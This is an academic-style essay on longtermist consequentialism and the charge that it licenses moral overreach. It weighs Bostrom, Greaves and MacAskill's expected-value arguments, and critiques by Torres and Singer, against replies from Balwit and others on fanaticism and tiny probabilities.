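# Longtermist consequentialism and the charge of moral overreach

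## How the far future comes to dominate a welfare-maximising ethics

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. People who call for long-range thinking about poverty or climate change normally plan over decades, or at most a century or so, but longtermists hold that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025).

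Longtermists need not be consequentialists, but longtermism is starkest when combined with consequentialism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no available act has better consequences. A consequentialist who counts the whole future must say that the right act is the one that most improves the universe over all time to come. Critics object that the interests, rights and projects of people alive today then count for almost nothing in the sum. They fear that pursuing far-future value could lead to extreme demands on people, neglect of present need, violation of rights, and rule over others without their consent. "Overreach" is shorthand for these dangers. Whether the charge is justified depends on which claims longtermists actually make, and stating those claims requires some terminology.

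### The vocabulary

On the consequentialist view, a doctor does right to lie if the lie would leave everyone concerned better off than either the truth or silence would. Consequentialism alone does not settle what makes one outcome better than another. Total utilitarians hold that the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, whoever they are and whenever they live. By this measure, a world of ten people at a welfare level of 5 (50 in all) is better than a world of four people at a level of 10 (40 in all). Creating a happy person also adds to the sum, just as making an existing person happier does.

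The words "whenever they live" express impartiality between times. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, illustrate it with a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, where nothing else turns on the decision. It seems clear to them that one should save the two. Someone who disagreed merely because the two live later would have what economists call a positive rate of pure time preference. (Preferring a pound today to a pound in ten years is another matter. We expect to be richer by then, so the later pound will do less for us, but a later pain hurts as much as an earlier one.)

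Nobody knows how the future will go, so longtermists usually compare acts by their expected value. An act's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-thousand chance of rescuing a thousand people is worth as much as rescuing one person for certain.

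Philosophers who deny that we should always bring about the best outcome appeal to two ideas. A side-constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to someone, even for the sake of a better outcome. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. A prerogative is a permission to give one's own life and attachments more weight than an impartial observer would. Greaves and colleagues imagine a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Her joy would outweigh the passer-by's annoyance at ruined clothes, so wading in has the best consequences, but one might well think the passer-by may refuse. Consequentialism, as defined above, can accept these ideas only as rules of thumb.

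### From Sidgwick to the supercluster

The impartial part of this argument dates back to *The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick, 1907), first published in 1874. Sidgwick took the utilitarian's aim to be universal happiness and thought it arbitrary to exclude the pleasure of any sentient being. From "the point of view of the universe", one person's good matters no more than another's, unless there is reason to expect more good in the one case. Sidgwick argued that the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness from this standpoint, so a utilitarian should care about the interests of future people as much as those of contemporaries. Sidgwick's one reservation was that our effects on later people, and even on whether they exist, are more uncertain.

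This gives a future person the same weight as anyone else, but it doesn't tell us how many future people there might be. Much of the difference between Sidgwick and present-day longtermists comes from later estimates of that number.

The Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that the worst aspect of a nuclear war that ended humanity would be the loss of trillions or more potential lives, along with everything humanity might still achieve, rather than the losses to everyone then alive (recounted in Beckstead 2013, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*). By 2011 Parfit was writing that we live "during the hinge of history" and that our descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be a critical period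 for the universe and not only for us.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) points out that Parfit asserts this claim in his written work without arguing for it. MacAskill takes it to mean that direct spending can do more expected good now than at any other time, and thinks this is quite unlikely to be true. He broadly advises impartial altruists to invest now instead, so that they or their successors can do more good later. This dispute is about timing, and the far future still dominates the calculation.

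Cosmic numbers entered the argument in between, with Bostrom (2003). *Astronomical Waste* estimates how much value is lost while humanity has yet to settle the accessible universe. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10^13 stars. With very advanced technology, the energy of one star might power 10^42 computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support about 10^38 simulated human lives. Each century of delay forfeits that many lives, or some 10^29 every second. Bostrom also offers a more cautious estimate that does not rely on simulated minds. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion lives a second.

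Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should care far more about whether space settlement happens at all than about how soon. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that we could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom calls the threats at issue existential risks, meaning those that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. For the standard utilitarian, he concludes, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!"

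This conclusion depends partly on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" utilitarian, whose obligations are primarily to people who exist now or will come to exist, and who therefore sees no loss in the mere absence of happy lives. If nobody now alive will survive to enjoy the settled universe, sudden extinction would, on this view, take about forty years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That would be a vast disaster, but in the same range as world poverty or disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important without dominating everything else. If some living people might survive long enough to share in the riches, their own stakes could be astronomical. Even then, the person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance safety against speed, because people who die of old age while waiting get nothing, whereas the total view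 always puts safety first.

Beckstead gave the argument a more general form. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some things we could do would be expected to shape our descendants' path in "not-ridiculously-small" ways (making the future a millionth better would be enough). Beckstead concludes that doing what is best for that path matters most, from a global perspective and in expectation. One way to do this is to prevent extinction. Another is to bring about "trajectory changes", lasting shifts in how things go, of which the rise of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution may be past examples.

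Beckstead is not highly confident in the thesis but thinks it could well be true and deserves more credence than most thoughtful people give it. Still, it changed at least one of Beckstead's priorities. By ordinary standards that take animals seriously, reducing suffering on factory farms is extremely important. Beckstead came to rate it much lower, reasoning that it does very little to shape the far future, though the suffering itself is no less bad.

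### The case for axiological strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give all this its most exact form in *The case for strong longtermism*, now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* alongside work by critics. They call their main thesis axiological strong longtermism, where "axiological" means concerning what is good or valuable. It holds that, in the most important decisions agents face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins surprisingly late, say a hundred years after the decision. "Best" means best in prospect, given the evidence available at the time of choice, rather than best in actual outcome.

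Greaves and MacAskill defend a narrower thesis than the longtermist slogan suggests. The important decisions it covers are how a society or an individual should spend money that isn't restricted to a particular cause, and which career an individual should choose. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, distinguishes the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and leaves open which is more plausible. Greaves and MacAskill claim that the available far-future benefits are many times larger than the near-future ones, not that the near-future ones are small.

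To show this, they need an estimate of how many people there could be. They take six scenarios from Toby Newberry's estimates. The estimate for each scenario is its duration multiplied by the number of lives civilisation could sustain per century.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lifespan of a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
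| Earth, with digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

"Digital life" means conscious beings that run on computers. The scenarios in the lower rows greatly raise the expected number of lives even if a reader finds them fantastic. A 0.01% credence in the biological Milky Way scenario alone adds 10^32 lives to the total. Pessimism has a much smaller effect, since a 50% chance of no future at all only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate. They also consider 10^18 and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14 (a hundred trillion), which gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds. Greaves and colleagues also arrive at 10^14 by assuming ten billion people a century and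 only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable.

The size of the future matters to the argument only if we can affect it. The effects of most of our actions may fade, like those of a push given to a golf ball on a windy putting green. But if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. Greaves and colleagues use this analogy to explain persistent states, which tend to last for a very long time once they come about. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is a world in which artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, holds power for as long as civilisation lasts, whether it pursues its own goals or those of an authoritarian ruler. An action that shifts the odds between persistent states has lasting effects.

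Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the safety of advanced AI with insecticide-treated bed nets in malarial regions, which they use as a rough ceiling on near-term good. Bed nets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. That spending therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives at stake, this reduction is worth 10^9 lives in expectation, or one life per dollar. Spending $100 on AI safety thus saves 100 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as spending it on bed nets.

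It pays to see where the 4,000 comes from. Greaves and MacAskill run the same sum for other dangers, with these results in expected lives saved per $100:

| Use of the money | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining very large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
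| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the main estimate everything beats bed nets by an enormous margin. On the restricted one, asteroid detection falls far short and pandemic preparedness falls slightly short, so that AI alone carries the conclusion, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides the AI figures. The asteroid row is not very stable either. Greaves and colleagues, writing in the same year, cite an estimate by Jason Matheny on which a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact this century. On 10^14 lives that comes to $400 a life, or 0.25 lives per $100, more than eight thousand times the figure in the table. The two projects differ, as do the assumptions about how deadly an impact would be, but it is a fair warning about how much the outputs move with the inputs. (Whether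 probabilities this small and this conjectural can bear the weight at all is a separate dispute.)

The moral assumptions matter at least as much. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat the argument, and the restricted case shows why. If one discounts welfare at 1% a year and population holds steady at ten billion lives a century, the entire future, however long, counts for roughly as much as one century of lives, about 10^10 instead of 10^14. The same $100 of AI spending then saves about 0.01 lives in expectation, fewer than it would if spent on bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill reply that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

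The argument depends less on the total view of population than one might expect. A person-affecting theorist can deny that extinction deprives anyone of anything, which would undermine the asteroid and pandemic rows of the table. But if the danger is a bad AI-controlled civilisation with a huge population, a great many future beings will exist either way, and most theories of population give weight to how well their lives go. Greaves and MacAskill therefore regard the AI case as more robust. The AI row, which is poorly measured, then has to support the argument under person-affecting views as well as under the total view.

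### A ranking of options and a duty to choose

Three claims go by the name of longtermism, and they differ in how much they could justify. The weakest is the definition given at the start, that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. Someone can accept it and still hold that reducing present poverty is another. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) defend a similarly modest claim about institutions, because they think the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action.

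Axiological strong longtermism is far bolder, but it remains a claim about value. If one grant has 4,000 times the expected value of another, it does not follow that a donor must make the better grant or give it any particular share of a salary, still less that anyone may take the money from somebody else. Beckstead's dissertation asks only how good it would be to shape the far future. It explicitly leaves aside how much the present generation must sacrifice and how the far future weighs against special obligations or justice.

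Only a deontic claim, a claim about what we ought to do, could justify an action, whether that action is changing careers or doing serious harm. Greaves and MacAskill's deontic strong longtermism is such a claim. On this view, anyone making one of today's most important decisions has a duty to pick an option that comes close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

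For a consequentialist, the right option is the best one, so ranking the options is enough to establish a duty. Bostrom, writing for utilitarians, could therefore derive an imperative directly from a calculation. Everyone else needs a further premise, and Greaves and MacAskill offer one. They argue that when the stakes are very high, a near-best option is obligatory if it requires comparatively little personal sacrifice and violates no serious side-constraint. These conditions keep their claim about duty mostly to choices among charities, budgets and careers. A critic who reads the claim as permitting coercion or killing has to assume that side-constraints also give way, though a strict consequentialist does not recognise side-constraints at all.

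## The charge that the far future could justify anything

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who had earlier published a book defending the general idea of longtermism, is the best-known critic to read it as permitting coercion and killing. Torres made the case in 2021 in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs, and again in *Against longtermism*, published in Aeon, both under the name Phil Torres. Torres writes in Current Affairs that longtermism has "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", and asks, if the end is a utopia of 10^58 simulated people, "would any means be off-limits?"

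Much of Torres's case is arithmetic. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10^23 biological humans. Suppose you could either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001% of those future humans. That percentage is ten billion people, so Torres expects a longtermist to choose them. In another example, Greaves and MacAskill must choose between two buttons. One would save a million living people. The other would cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, with 10^14 lives still to come. By their own figures, the two options are equally good, so Torres says they would have to toss a coin.

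These are choices about whom to help, but Torres also borrows a thought experiment about doing harm from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. The head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with it. Häggström worries that a president who took Bostrom's reasoning to heart might decide it was worth killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

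Torres agrees that we should care equally about people whenever they exist, but objects to treating the non-existence of possible people as a loss on the scale of mass death, and to ranking disasters by whether humanity eventually recovers. On that ranking, Torres writes in Aeon, a climate catastrophe that cut the population by 75% for two thousand years would be like a ninety-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two. Torres has since widened the attack. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), an interview with Current Affairs, Torres also criticizes the whole movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career. Farsight, a magazine about the future, describes Torres as one of the most vocal opponents of "TESCREAL", Torres's acronym for a family of movements from transhumanism to longtermism.

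Peter Singer is a more surprising critic because he is a utilitarian. *The Hinge of History* (Singer 2021) responds to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had argued that we may be living in the brief period when the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. Singer grants that this could be true. But he warns, crediting Torres with the point, that the prospect can make every problem except extinction seem almost insignificant and can be used to justify almost anything that improves our odds of spreading beyond Earth. He notes that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis considered the goal of a "Thousand-Year Reich" enough reason to exterminate or enslave those they deemed inferior.

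Singer does not suggest that any present advocate of longtermism would condone atrocities, but he adds that Marx never imagined that a regime ruling in his name would terrorise its people. He advises reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also benefit present and near-future people, such as helping them to escape poverty and get an education. Torres later quoted Singer in support, so the two should not count as independent sources.

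### What Bostrom wrote

Most of the quotations used to support the charge come from Bostrom. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argues in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Torres quotes selectively. This is true of some passages but less so of others.

The most notorious phrase comes from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. After listing disasters that include car accidents, Chernobyl, AIDS and both world wars, Bostrom writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of these are "mere ripples". In context, he is arguing that we learned to handle danger from disasters that left survivors, so our habits may fail us against one that leaves none. Shortly before, he says that calling a disaster endurable does not mean calling it acceptable, and he describes a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as extremely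 horrible. But just after the "ripples" phrase, he also says that these events have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. Torres objects to measuring them this way.

Torres also quotes a later paper in which Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit points out that Bostrom says in the next sentence that perhaps we should view both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Torres replies that this concession has almost no influence on Bostrom's thought, whereas the concept of existential risk has a great deal. That may be so, but a reader of the *Current Affairs* essay would not know that Bostrom had made the concession.

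Torres also quotes Bostrom's advice to treat the reduction of existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four", but leaves out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". The omission matters, though less than Balwit implies. In the abstract of the same paper, Bostrom says that some mixed ethical views, which add other criteria to utilitarian ones, will reach a similar conclusion, though he ends the paper more cautiously, saying that such views might or might not, depending on what they add. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by longtermists at the research group Forethought, restates the "priority" line with its restriction to utilitarians, but also reports that Bostrom later called existential risk the dominant consideration whenever we act out of impersonal concern. That later claim applies to many people who are not utilitarians, but it leaves them free to act on other concerns.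 Bostrom's 2002 paper also calls its version of the principle a rule of thumb at best, because there are clearly other moral objectives.

The passage that context softens least is the 2002 paper's recommendation to keep "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". Bostrom imagines that a laboratory has developed a technology that others could soon use to build self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere, and that no defence yet exists. He argues that states should agree to regulate and monitor the technology, and that any state that refuses should face pressure and, if persuasion fails, force, even if it has attacked nobody. He says in his own voice, without the qualifier "for utilitarians", that the danger overrides the normal prohibition on violating national sovereignty.

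Bostrom does require that catastrophe be highly probable without intervention and that the force be no greater than necessary, and he adds that the people of the offending country may deserve compensation. One could also reach his conclusion without counting future lives, since the machines would kill everyone now alive. His position is therefore very different from support for bombing Germany over a one-in-a-million risk. But Torres is right that Bostrom keeps preemptive violence among the options, as he does global surveillance in later work.

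Balwit's more general defence is that working out what a view implies differs from holding it. Philosophers who discuss runaway trolleys do not want to push anyone in front of one, and Bostrom, she says, is not even a consequentialist. His *Infinite Ethics* supports this to some extent. In it he considers theories on which, in a universe with infinitely many people, it would be ethically indifferent whether we cause another holocaust or prevent one, and he treats that implication as a reductio ad absurdum if anything is. Torres replies in *A Harmful Idea* that the criticism is aimed at the view, not at Bostrom, and that people who study existential risk aim to change the world, not merely describe it. The 2002 paper does end with a list of policy recommendations.

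### Three meanings of "licenses"

Whether it matters that Bostrom holds the view depends on what the critics are alleging. The claim that longtermism "licenses" atrocities could mean any of three things, and Torres and Singer switch between them without much warning.

One charge is that longtermist consequentialism implies that the overreaching act is right. To show this, a critic needs a valid argument from claims that longtermists accept, and an act that really would be best by their standard. Neither history nor Bostrom's private opinions can help establish the charge.

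A charge of influence is that people who believe the theory become more likely to overreach, whether or not they have understood it correctly. This is a claim about psychology and politics, and supporting it would require evidence that believers do more harm than similar people with other ideals, or than they themselves would have done without the belief. A single atrocity by a sincere believer would be suggestive but not conclusive, since people commit atrocities for many reasons.

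The last charge is that people who want power anyway may use the far future as a respectable excuse for taking it. To support this charge, a critic needs evidence that such people use the excuse, that it persuades someone whose help or silence they need, and that the excuses they already had would have worked less well. The charge could hold even if everyone who believes the theory is blameless and the theory is true.

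### Overreach as a consequence of the theory

Set out in steps, the charge of implication runs as follows.

1. The far future holds vastly more expected value than the present, and we can affect it.
2. When that much is at stake, we ought to do what is best.
3. Neither personal cost nor other people's rights can outweigh so much value.
4. Some overreaching acts would in fact be best for the far future.
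5. So some overreaching acts are right.

People who doubt that we can foresee the long-run effects of our actions, or that tiny probabilities of enormous value should guide us, reject step 1. Those who think that morality often permits us to do less than the best reject step 2. Greaves and MacAskill accept step 2 only with their conditions about sacrifice and side-constraints, so they do not need step 3. A threshold deontologist, who holds that side-constraints give way once enough value is at stake, rejects step 3 only below that threshold. This position is uncomfortable when as many as 10^24 lives are at stake.

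A strict consequentialist has fewer ways to reject the argument. If the best act is always the right one, steps 2 and 3 hold by definition, so anyone who also grants step 1 must either deny step 4 or accept the conclusion.

In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021), a reply to an earlier short book by Torres, Haydn Belfield concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are sound. But he regards the claim that longtermism justifies mass murder as a classic objection to every form of consequentialism. The classic replies are to dispute the hypothetical case or to point out that other moral views would also require the terrible act. Belfield adds that a longtermist need not be a utilitarian.

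Even so, counting the far future makes the old objection considerably worse, as a rough calculation shows. Germany has about 83 million people. If only the eight billion people now alive counted, killing all 83 million would be justified, on a bare count of lives, if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. If we add Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, a reduction of about one in 1.2 million is enough. On their main estimate of 10^24, roughly one in 10^16 is enough. The one-in-a-million risk from Häggström's lunatic falls far short of the first threshold but passes the other two. For a utilitarian, counting the future therefore extends the objection from dire and fairly obvious emergencies to risks too small for anybody to measure.

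The consequentialist's best reply is that this calculation omits the ways the attack itself could raise the risk of extinction. A nuclear assault on Germany could start a wider war, destroy what trust exists between nuclear powers and make later catastrophes harder to prevent. These effects would very probably add more than one in a million to the risk of extinction, in which case the attack would fail on the longtermist's own terms. Balwit argues more generally that when longtermism seems to recommend something that would damage the long-term future, the fault lies with an overly simple version of it.

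Torres thinks this kind of reply misses the point. The clearest exchange is about a passage in Beckstead's dissertation. Beckstead finds it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres finds this appalling and argues that it supports white supremacy, in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense of the term. Balwit replies that Beckstead regards the lives as equally valuable in themselves, and that other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. (As a graduate student with an income of about $20,000 a year, Beckstead was giving thousands of dollars to fight global poverty.) Torres responds that if a theory led to the conclusion that we should kill babies, it would have gone seriously wrong,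 even if there were always contingent reasons not to kill them in practice.

This is a fair point about what makes acts wrong, since most of us do not think the case against killing babies depends on a calculation of the consequences. But Torres has also changed the conclusion. If step 4 is false of every act actually open to us, the argument shows only that overreach would be right in circumstances we may never face. That may be a good reason to reject consequentialism, but it is a much weaker reason to fear a genocide.

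Another of Torres's cases depends on how longtermists count people. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to go off in a thousand years and kill a million people. Suzy devises a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If the loss of welfare is the same and only the total matters, anyone willing to torture Joey to stop the bomb should be equally willing to torture Suzy to stop her technology. Torres says that many moral theories would allow torturing Joey under perfect knowledge, but that torturing Suzy is in no way permissible. This is hard for a total utilitarian to answer, but a longtermist who cares how well future people live, and not how many there are, can treat the cases differently.

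### Influence and cover

Singer's historical comparison belongs with the other two charges, and it is stronger for Marxism than for Nazism. Nazi doctrine specified its victims in advance and classed them as inferior. Longtermists hold that people matter equally whatever their race and whenever they live, so the comparison with Nazism rests only on a shared interest in long periods of time. Marxism is closer because it too promised a better future for all humanity. Balwit accepts that utopian ideologies have led to some of the gravest atrocities in recent history, and calls it an open question whether longtermism is more susceptible than others.

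Balwit's reassurances are partly about character. Longtermists took up their cause to reduce suffering, many of them donate regularly, and a good number avoid meat for the animals' sake. Singer had already granted this about the present generation of longtermists, but he worried about their successors. Balwit's other evidence is more relevant. Longtermists have themselves written about the dangers of taking expected value too literally, and several of their organisations warn against doing harm for good ends. Many longtermists give weight to more than one moral theory, which gives them a reason to avoid drastic acts that only one theory would support. Häggström, who devised the German example, is a longtermist himself and resents Torres's use of it. These are real safeguards, but nobody has shown whether they would hold in a larger movement or in a government.

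Readers of Singer's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised further objections. One thought that the argument proved too much, because a critic could have told the young Singer that his concern for billions of suffering farm animals might someday be used to justify genocide. Any view that ranks problems by importance can be abused in the same way. Another asked why we should class longtermism with utopian ideologies rather than with movements that widened the circle of moral concern, such as (one might add) the campaign against slavery. That reader also insisted on separating the truth of a view from the effects of publicising it.

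These objections show that Singer has not refuted longtermism, though he did not claim to. They are weaker against the charge that longtermist ideas could inspire crimes. Many ideals have inspired crimes, so it makes sense to ask which features made those crimes more likely. A plausible candidate is the promise of a future payoff so large that it outweighs present suffering. One reader replied that some moral views rule out atrocities on principle, whereas an act utilitarian can rule them out only because of their expected results. Someone who believes in firm side-constraints still has a reason not to commit a massacre, even if they miscalculate its expected value.

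The critics lack comparative evidence. Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists, and suggests that people who believe the stakes are cosmic may go to extraordinary lengths against opponents. If the report is accurate, it shows intolerance of critics, which is common in movements of every kind. One forum reader who defended longtermism said they had never seen a prominent researcher on existential risk publicly recommend violence. Bostrom's passage on preemptive force is an exception, though a conditional one. Since then, critics have most often cited the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder funded longtermist work. The evidence in these exchanges makes the charge of influence a reasonable suspicion but does not establish it.

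Balwit imagines an autocrat who uses longtermism as cover, claiming to serve the long-term future while ignoring the needs of his subjects, and replies that one could abuse almost any ideology in this way. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the possibility of abuse makes longtermism false, but it doesn't address how useful longtermism would be as an excuse. The defence that critics quote selectively doesn't help here either, because an ambitious minister could drop the words "for standard utilitarians" just as a hostile essayist can.

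Torres also describes a milder kind of cover. Longtermism appeals to the very rich, Torres argues, because it excuses them from worrying much about poverty and climate change and even implies that they are better people for attending to grander things. Torres cites wealthy technology entrepreneurs who play down climate change, among them Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, who said that climate change was not an existential risk without runaway warming. But Tallinn's claim is about whether warming would end civilisation for good, and someone who makes it can still think warming terrible. Balwit adds that longtermists are asking where the next dollar would do most good. At the time, philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to climate work and roughly $200 million a year to longtermist causes, and she thinks almost all longtermists would want society to spend much more on the climate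 than it does. None of this shows what Tallinn or anyone else would have funded instead.

A would-be tyrant could justify abuses by falsely claiming to act for future generations. Belfield observes that these generations have no voice or vote in our politics, and takes this as a reason to speak up for them. It also means that they can never contradict the tyrant, and nobody alive today will see whether the promised benefits arrive. But the excuse works only on people who find it persuasive, and appeals to national security or national glory persuade far more people. Longtermists also have a particular reason to resist tyranny, since they count a permanent global dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. That reason applies with full force only to regimes that might last, and a dictatorship that looked likely to fall within a few decades would be, in Bostrom's terms, endurable.

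## Whether tiny chances and unpredictable effects can carry the argument

The charge of implication assumes that the far future holds vastly more expected value than the present and that we can affect it. One could object that expected value is not a good guide when almost all the value depends on a tiny probability. One could also accept expected value as a guide but argue that nothing we do now makes much difference to the far future, or that we can't foresee whether the difference will be good or bad.

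### A thousand lives or a quintillion

Greaves and MacAskill raise the first doubt about their own argument. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. It seems at least permissible to save the thousand. Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is preferring any tiny chance of a large enough good to a certain, moderate good. Greaves and MacAskill consider it one of the most likely places for their argument to fail.

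*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that giving up fanaticism, the obvious response, has its own drawbacks. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by a thousandth, so each looks like a bargain. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

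Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must accept one of three unwelcome results. A timid theory allows you to refuse one of the swaps to avoid a slight fall in probability, however large the devil makes the next prize. On a reckless theory, the last ticket is better than the first, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On the third kind of theory, which Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave aside, betterness is not transitive, so each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

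Timidity makes most sense if value has a ceiling. Someone who already expects a million happy years may gain little from ten million. This is harder to believe about rescuing people, since the last person pulled from a burning building matters as much as the first. Anyone who maximises expected value can avoid recklessness only if value has such a ceiling. Total utilitarians count every extra good life in full, so they have no ceiling and must be reckless.

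A ceiling also makes our choices depend on irrelevant facts. If additional good lives count for less as the total rises, the value of saving a thousand people depends on how many good lives there have already been, and we might have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whom to rescue. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) counts this among the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism. An online *Summary* of the paper gives the principle at stake as background independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when the same fixed outcome is added to both. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended the argument against other philosophers' objections.

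Wilkinson's main example is a choice about how to give away $2,000. One charity will certainly prevent one death from malaria. Another studies computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The fanatic funds the research even if the chance is 1 in 10^100, and even if the malaria charity would save a billion people. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this must be wrong but distrusts it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

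These findings are a good reason to distrust a vague feeling that some risk is negligible. They count less against someone who understands how small a chance of 1 in 10^100 is and still thinks it wrong to let a billion people die for it.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that we can then set it aside without being irrational. People managed without it for most of history. This leaves open how we should choose instead, but it is awkward for longtermists, because the far future dominates in their argument due to the same enormous values at which he thinks the theory fails.

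Recklessness has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that reckless agents prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Someone who divides their confidence among several moral theories and combines them by maximising expected utility must also be reckless if they give any credence to recklessness. This weakens one of the safeguards Balwit offered against atrocity, that many longtermists give weight to more than one moral theory, because it works only if they combine the theories in some other way.

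Fanaticism therefore permits more overreach. If we disregard very small probabilities, a president who wants to bomb Germany must show that the danger is at least reasonably likely. A fanatic doesn't have to meet any minimum probability, because a large enough payoff can make up for any probability above zero. But the bombing could also raise the risk of extinction, so which act is best depends on the difference between two numbers that nobody can estimate, and a leader who has already decided to attack can choose numbers that justify it.

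### Whose chance is tiny?

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the chances in the longtermist argument are not so small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet because of that risk. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times the cycling risk.

They admit that the case is less clear for individuals. A donor who gives $10,000 contributes a hundred-thousandth of that $1 billion, and so lowers the risk by about 1 in 10 billion. (They write $10 billion here, but the answer follows from the $1 billion they use earlier.) Hardly any ordinary precaution depends on a probability that low. They trust our intuitions about society's choices more than those about very low probabilities, and tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not undermine their case.

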